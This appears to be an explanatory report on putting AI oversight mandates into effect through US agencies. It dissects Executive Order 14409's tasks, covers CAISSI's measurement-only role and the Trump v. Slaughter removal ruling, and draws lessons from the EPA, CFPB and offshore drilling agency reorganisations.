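# Putting new AI oversight mandates into effect through existing government agencies

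## Who carries out an AI oversight mandate, and with what powers

An AI oversight mandate is a duty that a legislature, president or minister gives to a government agency, such as testing AI models before release or fining companies that break safety rules. The agency is usually older than the mandate. In the United States, the government's main testing team for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST dates from 1901 and still keeps the country's official time, as The National noted in *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026).

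A president can sign an order in a day, but the agency that must carry it out has staff whose skills and habits were shaped by earlier work, and only the legal powers that past legislatures granted. Orders often stall at this point. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, reviewed each requirement in two US executive orders on AI and one act of Congress, all from 2019 and 2020. In late 2022 they could verify that agencies had carried out fewer than 40 percent of the 45 requirements. They used only public documents, so agencies may have met some of the others without a public record, and the requirements mostly concerned the government's own use and promotion of AI rather than supervision of companies. But unseen compliance can't explain the whole shortfall, because some requirements were to publish information, and nearly half of the agencies had not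 published the required list of their AI uses.

### Statutes, executive orders and voluntary agreements

A statute is a law that a legislature has passed. It can create an agency, authorize its spending and place duties on private companies, with penalties for those that ignore them. It lasts until the legislature changes it or a court strikes it down.

An executive order is a written instruction from the US president to the executive branch, and it must draw on power the president already holds. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a primer for members of Congress, traces that power to Article II of the Constitution, which sets out the presidency, and to delegation by Congress. An order with a sound legal basis can have the force of law. It can tell an agency to use its existing powers sooner or for a new purpose, but it can't appropriate money or give the agency a power over companies that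 no statute contains. An older primer from the Congressional Research Service, also titled *Executive Orders*, says the president has no authority over private citizens except where the Constitution or a statute grants it.

Executive orders are also easy to undo. President Biden signed a broad order on AI safety, Executive Order 14110, on October 30, 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

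The president can change the terms agencies use, but only Congress can change a statute. In September 2026, Trump ordered agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the order covers official communications and other non-statutory documents, and for now the new term refers to the same technologies as the existing definition in federal statute.

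A company that breaks a voluntary agreement faces embarrassment rather than a fine, unless the agreement is also a contract. In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies signed a White House accord, promising to run internal monitoring teams, commission outside assessments and set up board committees to receive the audit reports. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) described the accord as voluntary and "morally binding". Six weeks later, the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Vague wording also makes it hard to tell whether a company has broken its promise. Wang (2025) examined similar promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* and singled out underspecified commitments as something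 for policymakers to fix.

The advantage of voluntary arrangements is that they can start at once. Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on models' cyber capabilities, instructs agencies to design a testing framework but lets developers choose whether to join. Its text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rules out reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing. A statute could go further. One candidate is the FRONTIER Act, but its sponsor was still rewriting the bill at the start of December 2026, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026).

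### Testing bodies and regulators

A testing body measures what a product does and reports the result, while a regulator can make a company act, for example by handing over documents, withdrawing a product or paying a fine. Some agencies do both. According to ABC News, the US car-safety regulator runs cars with crash-test dummies into walls, publishes the data and then sets national safety standards.

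The US AI testing center's role is limited to measurement. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the center's tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, mainly cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article from the summer of 2026, praised the center's technical talent but noted that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally obliged to listen to it. No statute set out its responsibilities either, though a bill before a House committee would have done so.

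The Commerce Department, NIST's parent, does have enforcement powers through its Bureau of Industry and Security, which polices exports and can bring administrative cases or refer suspects for prosecution. In 2026, the government used export controls to block two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. The department's testing center is separate from the bureau. According to Transformer, the center seems to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, but its evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision.

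A body without legal power can still matter. Britain's equivalent of the American center has no direct regulatory powers, but Transformer noted that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that the British testers had found and none that the American center had found.

Six bodies recur in the current cases:

- The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is the US testing center, which began as the AI Safety Institute and was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) from June 2025 until autumn 2026.
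- NIST, which houses CAISSI, develops measurement methods and technical standards, many of which companies adopt by choice.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals-intelligence agency, has the job under Executive Order 14409 of deciding which models have strong enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models".
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian government networks and can issue binding directives to federal agencies, though not to AI developers.
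- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the British government's testing and research body for frontier AI.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, a statute that allows the Commission to demand information and impose fines.

### The people who do the work

Agencies hire career civil servants on merit, and these staff normally stay when the government changes. Political appointees normally arrive and leave with a president or minister. An appointee who takes over an agency therefore works with inherited staff, meaning people whom somebody else chose, often for a different job. The term also covers employees who come from another body, as when a government merges two agencies or moves a team between them.

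CAISSI's inherited staff have continued their work through political changes, but some may now be moved. The center began under Biden and continued through the repeal of his AI order, a change of president and two changes of name. As of summer 2026, Transformer's sources said it was still testing frontier models as it always had. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a news website, that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. They would leave the measurement institute they had joined and report to the president's science policy director and the national cyber director.

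### The principal-agent problem

A leader who gives an order depends on people who know more about the work than the leader and may have other aims. Economists and political scientists call this the principal-agent problem. The leader is the principal, and the person or organization that carries out the order is the agent (not a software agent).

Delegation causes trouble when staff both know more than their leader and want something different. A leader can leave the work to better-informed staff who share the leader's goals, and can correct staff with other goals if the leader can see and understand everything they do. But when an official tells a minister that an evaluation will take six months, the minister can't tell whether the work really takes that long or the official doesn't want to do it.

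Agency staff may also have aims that aren't political, such as upholding scientific standards, pursuing the agency's older mission, or staying on good terms with companies that might employ them one day. They also answer to more than the president. Congress wrote the statutes they work under, and courts can hold them to those statutes, so an official who resists a president's instruction may be obeying Congress or a court.

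A president depends on agencies for information about AI, and those agencies depend on the companies that develop it. Lawrence and colleagues describe "extreme information asymmetries" between developers and policymakers. A president who asks whether a new model is dangerous may hear an adviser's summary of a staff report on tests that the developer agreed to.

One remedy is to shorten the reporting line, which the White House is attempting, perhaps among other aims, by taking closer control of CAISSI. Critics told ABC News that officials might alter or mute the center's findings to suit the tech industry, while others thought that being near the president could bring it prominence and perhaps money. A shorter reporting line lets a leader see more of what the staff are doing, but it also gives the staff a reason to withhold results the leader won't like. If they do, the leader will be worse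 informed than before.

### Will not, cannot, may not

An agency may fail to issue a report, carry out an inspection or impose a fine because its staff are unwilling, unable or not legally authorized to do so. Outsiders see much the same thing in each case.

In a hypothetical case, a minister tells a product-safety office to test whether every new frontier model can help people make chemical weapons, and to report within 60 days. The office misses the deadline.

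An office may have the chemists, computers and legal power it needs but lack the will to act, because its managers think the subject is a fad and have kept all the staff working on toaster recalls.

Or perhaps the managers are keen, but their office lacks the ability to do the work. They have assigned their four best people, all electrical engineers, and nobody in the office can judge whether a model's recipe for a nerve agent would work.

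Even an office that has hired the chemists it needs may lack the authority to make a developer hand over an unreleased model. Its lawyers may discover, after the developer declines, that its statute covers only products already on sale.

New managers might fix the problems in the toaster office. They would do little for the engineers, who need money and colleagues, and nothing about the statute. A minister who misjudges the cause of a problem can make it worse, for instance by dismissing the chemists for disloyalty when the law was the obstacle.

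In practice, it is hard to tell inability from unwillingness, partly because an unwilling official would also say "we don't have the authority." It helps to ask which provision stands in the way and what the staff would do next week if it were gone. Researchers also struggle to tell the two apart. Lawrence and colleagues attribute the poor record they found to a lack of expertise, leadership and staff, made worse by vague mandates. That may well be right, though the public documents they searched can't show whether anyone tried to write the missing plans. They also cite an analysis by Bolton, Potter and Thrower of 22,000 regulations reviewed by the White House's regulatory review office, where vacant leadership posts, thin staffing and heavy workloads held back rules that the president wanted. Because that office is part of the president's own budget office, bureaucratic resistance alone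 seems a weak explanation.

Unwillingness to enforce a mandate can also come from officials above the staff. In CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, four unnamed people familiar with the export bureau's enforcement arm said that dozens of investigations into suspected transfers of Nvidia chips to China nearly stopped in 2025. They blamed interference by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others, and said that frustrated investigators had begun passing cases to the FBI. Lutnick's spokesman called any allegation of interference "completely false". If the sources are right, the bureau would have looked inactive to outsiders even though its investigators had the willingness, skill and legal authority to act.

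### Four questions for any historical case

Governments have handed agencies hard technical mandates before, over pollution, medicines, nuclear reactors and aircraft. Whether the experience carries over to frontier AI depends on the answers to four questions:

- Could the agency compel firms?
- Could it obtain information independently of them?
- Could it hire the experts it needed?
- How fast did the regulated technology change?

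The car-safety regulator can set standards that manufacturers must meet. CAISSI has nothing to enforce, so lessons about how that regulator drafts standards are of limited use to it. The regulator also produces its own crash data. CAISSI can similarly produce its own data on open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them, and it has assessed two from China, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. But it needs an American company's consent to assess that company's unreleased model. Its information is therefore least independent before a release, when a warning would be most useful.

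Lawrence and colleagues quote an estimate that 60 percent of new machine-learning PhDs went into industry in 2020 and less than 2 percent into government. An agency that drew on a large pool of engineers willing to work for public pay found hiring easier. Government can still recruit some experts, though. CAISI, for example, hired Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on model alignment.

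The speed at which AI changes may be the hardest difference to allow for. A crash standard stays useful for years because cars change little from one year to the next. When Lawrence and colleagues finished their search in mid-November 2022, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, about 88 percent of the agencies that probably owed the public an AI plan under the 2019 order had still not produced one.

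## Turning an executive order into tasks an agency can perform

Before an agency can carry out an executive order, somebody has to break the text into jobs and put a name and a date beside each one. The agency's lawyers and program managers can do this by asking seven questions about every command in it:

- What is the verb? Staff can prove that they "released" or "formed" something. It is much harder to prove, or disprove, that they "prioritized" it.
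- Who must act? This is the official in front of the word "shall".
- Who is merely consulted? An official listed after "in consultation with" may comment on a decision but doesn't make it.
- When is the work due, and counting from which day?
- Which legal power will the agency use, or will it rely on companies' consent?
- Where will the money come from?
- What would show an outsider that the work is finished?

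### The eight dated tasks in Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409 is short enough to take apart completely. Its text in the Federal Register runs to three pages and contains eight dated tasks, six in section 2, which is mostly about cyber defense, and two in section 3, which is about frontier models. The deadlines run from June 2, 2026, when Trump signed the order, and not from its publication three days later, so they fell on July 2 and August 1. ("Secretary of War" is the administration's title for the defense secretary.)

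| Task | Who must act | Due | What would show completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritize the cyber defense of national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | July 2 | No obvious product, perhaps a revised plan or budget |
| Prioritize the cyber defense of the War Department's systems | Secretary of War | July 2 | The same |
| Release binding directives and other guidance, mainly to protect civilian federal systems | Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA's director | July 2 | A dated directive |
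| Form a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches | Secretary of the Treasury | July 2 | A working body with staff and participating companies |
| Determine whether federal grant programs have money for AI tools that detect software flaws | Director of the Office of Management and Budget | July 2 | A written finding |
| Expand the US Tech Force's hiring routes for cybersecurity specialists | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | August 1 | New vacancies and placements |
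| Develop a classified benchmarking process and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" | Secretaries of the Treasury, War (through the NSA's director) and Homeland Security (through CISA's director) | August 1 | A test procedure and a threshold, both probably secret |
| Design a voluntary framework for government access to models | The same three secretaries | August 1 | A framework document |

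The president didn't ask for progress reports on any of this, so the last column is a judgment about what evidence an outsider could reasonably expect.

Agencies could complete some of the tasks while changing little. The budget office only has to determine whether grant money exists, so a one-page memo finding none would be enough. The three secretaries have to "design" a framework, which they could do even if no developer joined it. The two commands to "prioritize" are weaker still, because almost any defensive work already under way could count. A ninth command, in section 4, requires the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It has the same weakness and no deadline.

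The order opens by citing "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" in general, so each agency has to find its own legal authority. CISA has its existing power over civilian agencies. The attorney general can use criminal statutes that Congress passed long ago and that section 4 lists by number. This is the only part of the order that relies on coercive power over private people. The rest of the work with companies depends on their agreement.

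### The NSA decides and Commerce is consulted

The NSA's director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science and technology assistant, CISA's director and, as appropriate, other War Department officials before deciding what counts as a covered frontier model. The order doesn't clearly say who applies that threshold to particular models. The sentence about the NSA director refers to "such a determination", which most naturally means choosing the threshold, and a later paragraph says only that "the Federal Government" will determine whether a particular model meets it. The NSA director presumably does both, but a careful agency lawyer would want written confirmation.

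The order mentions the Commerce Department once, among those the three lead departments must consult, and has it take part "through" the director of NIST. The department is not on the separate list for the NSA director's decision. The order doesn't name CAISI, as the testing center was called in June, or assign it a task. NIST's director could sensibly ask CAISI's staff to do the consulting, but the order doesn't require this.

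Summaries can blur these distinctions. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service published a useful task list that lists the NSA first for the benchmark and omits the Treasury, though the order makes three departments jointly responsible. The Service also noted that the order leaves unclear which organizations should do technical work such as building the benchmark. An official checking whether a task is hers should start with the order itself.

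### The access window, licensing and money

Under the voluntary framework, a developer could give the government access to a covered model for "up to 30 days" before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". These partners might be banks, hospitals or power companies that want to fix their systems before attackers can use the model. If a developer plans to release a model to its partners on September 30, it could give the government access on August 31 or as late as September 29, because 30 days is a maximum. The order doesn't tie this window to the public release, which might come weeks after the partner release or on the same day. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, which draws on reporting by Politico, industry representatives had argued that a longer timeline would slow their releases.

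The clause against mandatory licensing says only that nothing "in this section" authorizes such a requirement. A separate provision preserves the powers agencies hold under other laws, so Commerce could still apply export controls to Anthropic's models. The White House fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, omits "in this section", which makes the clause sound broader than it is.

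The president also made the whole order "subject to the availability of appropriations". Federal agencies can spend only the money Congress has given them, and only on purposes it has approved. An agency without suitable money for a task has a defensible reason not to do it. The Congressional Research Service singled out the Treasury's clearinghouse, for which the department had requested no specific funding in its fiscal 2027 budget. The only cost the order expressly assigns is that of publishing the order, which the War Department must pay.

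Another standard clause says that the order creates no right enforceable in court against the government. A hospital waiting for help from the clearinghouse couldn't use the order to sue the Treasury for missing the July 2 deadline. In practice, the pressure to meet a deadline has to come from the White House, Congress or the press.

### How an order reaches the staff

Agencies often help write the executive orders they receive. For his book *By Executive Order*, political scientist Andrew Rudalevige studied a random sample of 544 of the nearly 5,850 orders that presidents issued between 1937 and 2004. Law professor Christopher Walker summarized the results in *The Role of Federal Agencies in Presidential Administration*, published in Notice & Comment. Departments and agencies did most of the drafting for about six in ten orders, and nearly all of it for 44 to 49 percent. The median order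 took 33 days to prepare, though one took about four and a half years.

Rudalevige also found 237 draft orders that no president issued. The most common reason, in 37.1 percent of cases, was dissent from the bureaucracy.

Agencies can object to a draft executive order during central clearance, when the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) coordinates departments' views before the president signs it. Rudalevige (2023) traces the practice to the 1930s and notes that departmental experts can use it to vet even the White House's own ideas. He says OMB's role in preparing the president's yearly budget gives it unmatched information about the rest of the executive branch and real but limited leverage over departments.

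A president who wants a policy can have White House staff write it or get it from an agency. Pennington, in *Administration Administration*, describes this as Rudalevige's "make or buy" choice. Writing it in the White House keeps control close to the president, but the staff there may not know what the agency can do. An agency's draft will probably be workable, but the agency may leave itself room to avoid what it dislikes. It can also stall, and Pennington, a practicing lawyer, was alarmed by Rudalevige's accounts of agencies delaying decisions that a president wanted.

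Tara Leigh Grove, another law professor whose work Walker discusses, interviewed officials from four administrations and concluded that a president normally sees only the final draft of an executive order. She argues that courts should therefore stay close to the order's wording and give no weight to a White House memo that "clarifies" it afterward. If she is right, the fact sheet's broader account of the licensing clause should carry little weight.

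After the president signs an executive order, OMB may issue guidance on what agencies should submit, in what form and by when. A department head then assigns the task to an office, and a manager there assigns it to staff. Executive Order 14409 shortens this process for some agencies. For example, it assigns Homeland Security's tasks "through" CISA's director, so the department doesn't have to choose an office. For the clearinghouse, the order names only the treasury secretary, who has to find an office to run it before work can start.

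Finally, the staff need a legal instrument. A rule requires statutory authority, and the agency normally has to publish a draft and consider public comments before issuing it. A contract binds the parties that sign it, and the agency needs money to pay for whatever it buys. An agreement suits the access framework better. NIST's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic set a precedent by giving it access to major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service noted that those agreements didn't cover every frontier developer or provide for public transparency about the tests. A new agreement would also have to settle the protections that the order lists for developers, including those covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and the risk from government insiders.

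### How often agencies respond

Rudalevige's book mostly covers what happens before a president signs an executive order. Yeatman's *Is Presidential Administration Harder for Republican Presidents?* points out that Rudalevige admits in the last chapter that "we don't know" whether agencies then do what the president expected.

Kennedy (2014), in *Executive orders are not always effective and presidential attempts to gain control*, tried to measure how often agencies responded to executive orders from 1989 to 2011. He counted an agency as responding when it published a final rule that cited the order as part of its authority. By that measure, the chance that an agency responded to any given order was just under 2.5 percent. It rose to about 8.5 percent when the president named the agency and about 35 percent when the order asked for a formal rule. When both were true, it was over 67 percent.

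The 2.5 percent figure is easy to misuse because, as Kennedy stresses, many orders need no rule. Some just set up a temporary advisory committee, for example. None of the eight tasks in Executive Order 14409 asks for a rule either, so the agencies could complete every one on time and still count as unresponsive in a study like his. The 67 percent figure is more informative because it covers orders that told a particular agency to make a rule. It implies that about a third of those requests led to no rule that cited the order.

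Kennedy's other results weaken the case for blaming career staff. Agencies with a liberal or conservative reputation responded about equally to liberal and conservative presidents. But the response rate was lower when the agency head's views were further from the president's. It was also lower in agencies where political appointees made up a larger share of the workforce. Kennedy suggests that these agencies may have less competent management, but he calls this speculation and didn't test it. Another possible explanation is that presidents put more appointees into agencies they already expect to be difficult.

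Kennedy and Rudalevige (2025), in *Implementing executive orders in the administrative state*, joined the two lines of research. They again looked for final rules, this time following 103 orders from 1988 to 2004, and asked whether the agency had helped draft the order. For most agencies this made little difference, but those with more legal protection from the president responded less often when the White House had drafted the order without them. Responses also depended on how specific the instruction was and whether the agency had the capacity to comply. Anyone drafting an AI order would do well to name the agency, describe the product they want, check that the agency has people who can make it, and show those people the draft.

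### Independent agencies after Trump v. Slaughter

Every official with a task in Executive Order 14409 works in a part of the executive branch that presidents have always directed. Congress gave independent agencies more protection from presidential control. Agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, have several members with fixed terms, and Congress let the president dismiss those members only for specified kinds of misconduct or neglect. Presidents also limited their own control over these agencies. When President Clinton set up the modern system of White House review for new regulations in 1993, he exempted independent agencies from submitting theirs, according to Orrick's *Executive Order on Independent Regulatory Agencies* (2025).

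Trump ended that exemption on February 18, 2025, with Executive Order 14215. Its text, the Federal Register's *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025), requires independent agencies to send significant rules to OMB's regulatory review office before publishing them. The order also reaches well beyond rules:

- OMB sets performance standards for the heads of independent agencies and reports to the president on how well they meet them.
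- OMB can adjust how an agency may use its appropriation, and can forbid spending on a particular activity where the law permits.
- Each agency must create a post for a White House liaison and clear its strategic plan with OMB.
- The president's and attorney general's interpretations of the law bind all federal employees in their work.

The last item matters a good deal to an agency that is unsure of its powers. If the FTC's lawyers thought their statute covered a dangerous AI product and the attorney general disagreed, the lawyers would need permission to argue their view in a rule or a lawsuit. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but covers its supervision of banks.

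An order of this kind has more force if the president can dismiss people who ignore it. In March 2025, Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He didn't allege inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the statute's grounds for removal. Slaughter sued, and a district court ordered her reinstatement, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld these limits on removing FTC commissioners.

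In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court reversed that result on June 29, 2026, by six votes to three, and overruled what remained of the 1935 decision. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to remove the people who use it on his behalf. The majority considered the FTC to be using executive power when it writes binding rules, investigates companies, rules on cases against them, and sues in federal court.

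The decision directly concerned only the FTC, but *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will. The Court left several groups for later cases, including judges of specialized tribunals such as the Tax Court. It didn't explicitly address officials whom agency heads appoint, and the report says the ruling may also have implications for civil service protections. The Federal Reserve's status is less certain than some summaries suggest. The report interprets *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, as upholding protection for the Fed's governors, while *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes a narrow ruling that the government hadn't let the governor argue her case.

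The ruling changes who can direct a commission but not the commission's statutory powers. The majority noted that in earlier cases the Court had struck out only the faulty removal clause and kept the rest of the law. A president can now dismiss an FTC commissioner for refusing to support a case against an AI developer, or for insisting on bringing one, but still can't give the FTC the power to license models. The same limit applies when a president orders an independent regulator to rewrite its rules, as Trump did with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2025.

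### Presidential direction or statutory distance

Elena Kagan, now a Supreme Court justice, made the best-known case for presidential direction in "Presidential Administration", a 2001 article she wrote after working in the Clinton White House. She described how presidents steer agencies by reviewing their regulations, sending them directives and publicly claiming their actions as the president's own. She argued that this control makes agencies more democratic, because voters choose the president but not agency officials, and that it helps the public see who is responsible. The *Slaughter* majority similarly argues that people know whom to blame if one person is in charge.

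Shah (2023) replies that agencies have at least as much duty to follow the legislature's instructions as the president's. The president has a constitutional duty to carry out statutes for their own purposes, and Shah argues that presidential influence has in practice pulled agencies away from those purposes. If agencies write most orders, as Rudalevige's findings suggest, a president's signature may also hide who made the decision, which is Pennington's main complaint. A defender of Kagan's view could fairly answer that the president was free not to sign. But voters also need to see what the government did, which will be hard under Executive Order 14409 because the benchmarking process is classified.

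Those who favor protecting regulators from presidential control by statute start from the bargain that Congress made. In her dissent, which Justice Kagan joined, Justice Sotomayor traces independent commissions back to 1887. Both she and Justice Gorsuch, who was in the majority, suggested that Congress might never have given these agencies such broad powers without protecting them from the president. This protection is also attractive for AI oversight, because a regulator whose members can't lose their jobs for an unwelcome finding is more likely to publish one.

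The majority answered that an agency independent of the president is still subject to politics, and quoted Kagan's own article in support. An agency that doesn't fear the president will pay more attention to Congress, which controls its budget and can summon its leaders to hearings. This is a good reply to anyone who imagines a regulator free of all pressure, but a weaker one to Shah, who thinks agencies should listen to Congress. The case for presidential control is also stronger for political choices, such as how long to delay a useful product for the sake of safety, than for factual questions, such as whether a model can break into a bank's computers. Voters should be able to punish a president who gets a political choice wrong.

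Congress can still give an AI regulator some independence from the president. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum, or minimum number of members, before a commission can act, or a supermajority that would need at least one vote from the minority party. Congress could also require Senate approval for more junior posts. The Service warns that such rules might slow an agency down or stop it from acting at all. A president who wanted to stop it could now do so by dismissing members and leaving their seats empty.

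## Choosing an existing agency, a merged one or a new one

A government that wants new oversight of AI can add the job to an existing agency, merge teams from several departments into one agency, or create a new one and recruit its staff. The choice affects how soon work starts and what legal powers the staff have on the first day. It also determines what working habits they bring, which other goals compete with oversight, and how easily the next government can undo the arrangement.

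An existing agency can usually start soonest because it already has offices, lawyers, security clearances and a payroll. It also has legal powers, though they may not fit the new mandate. Staff are likely to treat the new subject as a variety of the one they already handle, and the new duty has to compete with older ones for the agency head's time. This competition is worst when the agency's main job is to help the companies it must now oversee. A unit added to an existing agency may last for years if it attracts little notice, but unless a statute protects it, its department can shrink, rename or redirect it without asking Congress.

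A merged agency takes longer to set up but begins with working teams and the powers those teams already used. A merger can also move a team out of a department whose other goals conflict with oversight. But managers may spend a year or more reconciling pay scales, computer systems and different ideas of how hard to press a company. After that, dismantling the agency would be nearly as much trouble as creating it was, which gives it some political protection.

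A new body can hire people who want this particular job, and it has no older mission to defend. But it is normally the slowest choice, it can't compel companies until a legislature gives it that power, and it has few allies if a hostile government takes office soon after it is created. Britain avoided some of the delay in 2023 by recruiting outside researchers into a taskforce within its science department. The taskforce became what is now UK AISI before the end of the year, but it had no power to make companies cooperate.

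### The Environmental Protection Agency in 1970

Before 1970, several US departments shared pollution control, and some had conflicting duties. The Department of Agriculture, for example, both promoted farming and registered pesticides. On July 9, 1970, President Nixon sent Congress a plan to move the work into a single Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which opened on December 2. He could act that fast because the law then let a president's reorganization plan take effect unless Congress objected, a power that lapsed in 1984.

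The Environmental Protection Agency took in the water-quality administration from the Interior Department, the air-pollution and solid-waste offices from the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, and the pesticide registration staff from the Department of Agriculture. It also took over setting environmental radiation standards from the Atomic Energy Commission. The new agency had between 5,000 and 6,000 employees, most of them transferred.

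William Ruckelshaus, the first administrator of the EPA, began enforcing almost at once. In December 1970, he gave Atlanta, Cleveland and Detroit 180 days to stop breaking water-quality rules or face court action. The agency also referred industrial polluters to the Justice Department under an 1899 law against dumping refuse in navigable waters. These powers already existed, but Ruckelshaus used them more aggressively than earlier officials had. The agency gained stronger powers on December 31, when Nixon signed amendments to the Clean Air Act, and it issued its first national air standards four months later.

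The transferred pesticide staff were more controversial. In 1971, Ruckelshaus declined to suspend the insecticide DDT immediately, citing staff reviews that found no imminent danger. Environmentalists complained that many of the reviewers were crop-pest specialists from the Department of Agriculture who were too sympathetic to farming. The reviewers may simply have read the evidence differently. In June 1972, after long hearings, Ruckelshaus overruled the hearing examiner and banned most remaining uses of DDT. He could do this because the law let him make the final decision and the hearings had given him evidence from outside his staff.

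The merger that created the EPA was never complete. In 1995, the National Academy of Public Administration, a research body chartered by Congress, told lawmakers that the agency's air, water and waste programs still worked too separately. Congress had contributed to the problem by writing a separate statute for each program. But the agency lasted, even through troubled leadership from 1981 to 1983.

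### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2011

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) was partly a merger and partly a new body. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress took consumer-protection duties from seven federal agencies, including the Federal Reserve and several bank regulators, and gave them to the bureau. President Obama signed the law on July 21, 2010, and the duties moved exactly a year later. Some bank examiners transferred with them, and the bureau recruited many other staff from outside. By the end of 2011, it had about 750 employees.

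The year of preparation helped, but the bureau opened without a Senate-confirmed director. Two inspectors general had advised in January 2011 that, without a confirmed director, the bureau could use the powers it inherited over large banks but not its new powers over payday lenders and other nonbank firms. It began supervising those firms only in January 2012, after Obama appointed Richard Cordray as director while the Senate was away.

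The bureau announced its first enforcement action in July 2012, two years after the law passed. Its examiners had found that Capital One's call-center contractors misled customers into buying extras with their credit cards. The bank agreed to refund about $140 million and pay the bureau a $25 million penalty. But in 2014, the bureau's inspector general found that the bureau had issued many examination reports late and needed to apply its rating standards more consistently.

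Congress tried to shield the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from politics by funding it through the Federal Reserve and limiting the president's power to remove its director. The Supreme Court struck down the limit on removal in 2020. In February 2025, an acting director ordered most work to stop, and that April the administration tried to dismiss roughly 1,500 of about 1,700 employees, which led to a long court fight. Congress then cut the bureau's maximum funding by nearly half. The bureau still had its powers by law, but that didn't ensure that a hostile leader would use them.

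### Dividing the offshore drilling agency after 2010

The Minerals Management Service leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them, and inspected their rigs. On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and started a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. On May 19, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the agency split up. He didn't need a new statute, because an earlier secretary had created the agency by order in 1982.

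The agency had about 1,700 employees. Its revenue collectors moved to a separate Interior office in October 2010. The rest worked in a temporary bureau until October 2011, when Salazar split them between the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which handles leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement. So for more than a year, many of them were writing new drilling rules and reviewing permits while also reorganizing their own agency.

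In October 2011, days after it opened, the safety bureau cited BP and the contractors Transocean and Halliburton over the disaster. Interior had not cited contractors directly before. But the bureau remained under the same assistant secretary as the leasing bureau, which gave it less independence than the presidential commission on the spill had recommended.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that the reorganization left many problems in place. In July 2012, it reported that Interior had finished the restructuring but still had trouble assessing risk, running its information systems, and hiring, training and keeping staff. In February 2016, it found that the safety bureau was still using investigation policies from before the disaster, and that further restructuring had reversed some of the changes meant to strengthen environmental oversight.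 These findings show that separating inspectors from revenue collectors didn't make the inspectors better at investigating. They don't show that the split was a mistake, since the old agency might have done worse.

### Which lessons carry over to frontier AI

The four questions for historical cases give different answers for each agency:

| Question | EPA | CFPB | Offshore safety bureau |
|---|---|---|---|
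| Could it compel firms? | Yes, and more strongly under later statutes | Yes, though some powers had to wait for a director | Yes, through permits, inspections and fines |
| Could it obtain information independently? | Partly, from its laboratories and state monitors | Yes, from bank examinations and customers' complaints | Partly, but it relied heavily on operators |
| Could it hire the experts it needed? | Mostly | Yes, at pay similar to the Federal Reserve's | With difficulty, because oil companies paid more |
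| How fast did the technology change? | Slowly | Moderately | Quickly in deep water, where rules lagged behind |

The EPA's fast start would be the hardest part of its example for a merged AI agency to repeat. Ruckelshaus could threaten cities with legal action in his first month because the staff transferred to the EPA came from programs that already had laws to enforce. An agency made from CAISI and CISA's AI specialists would have good testers but no power over a developer that declined to take part in testing. A president who wanted to repeat Nixon's merger would also probably need Congress to pass a law first.

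The CFPB's examiners are a better model. They had a legal right to inspect banks regularly, and that access led to the bureau's first case. An AI regulator could examine developers in the same way, including unreleased models they use internally. The bureau's two-year wait for a first case was tolerable in consumer banking but may be too long for AI, because a developer might release several generations of models in that time.

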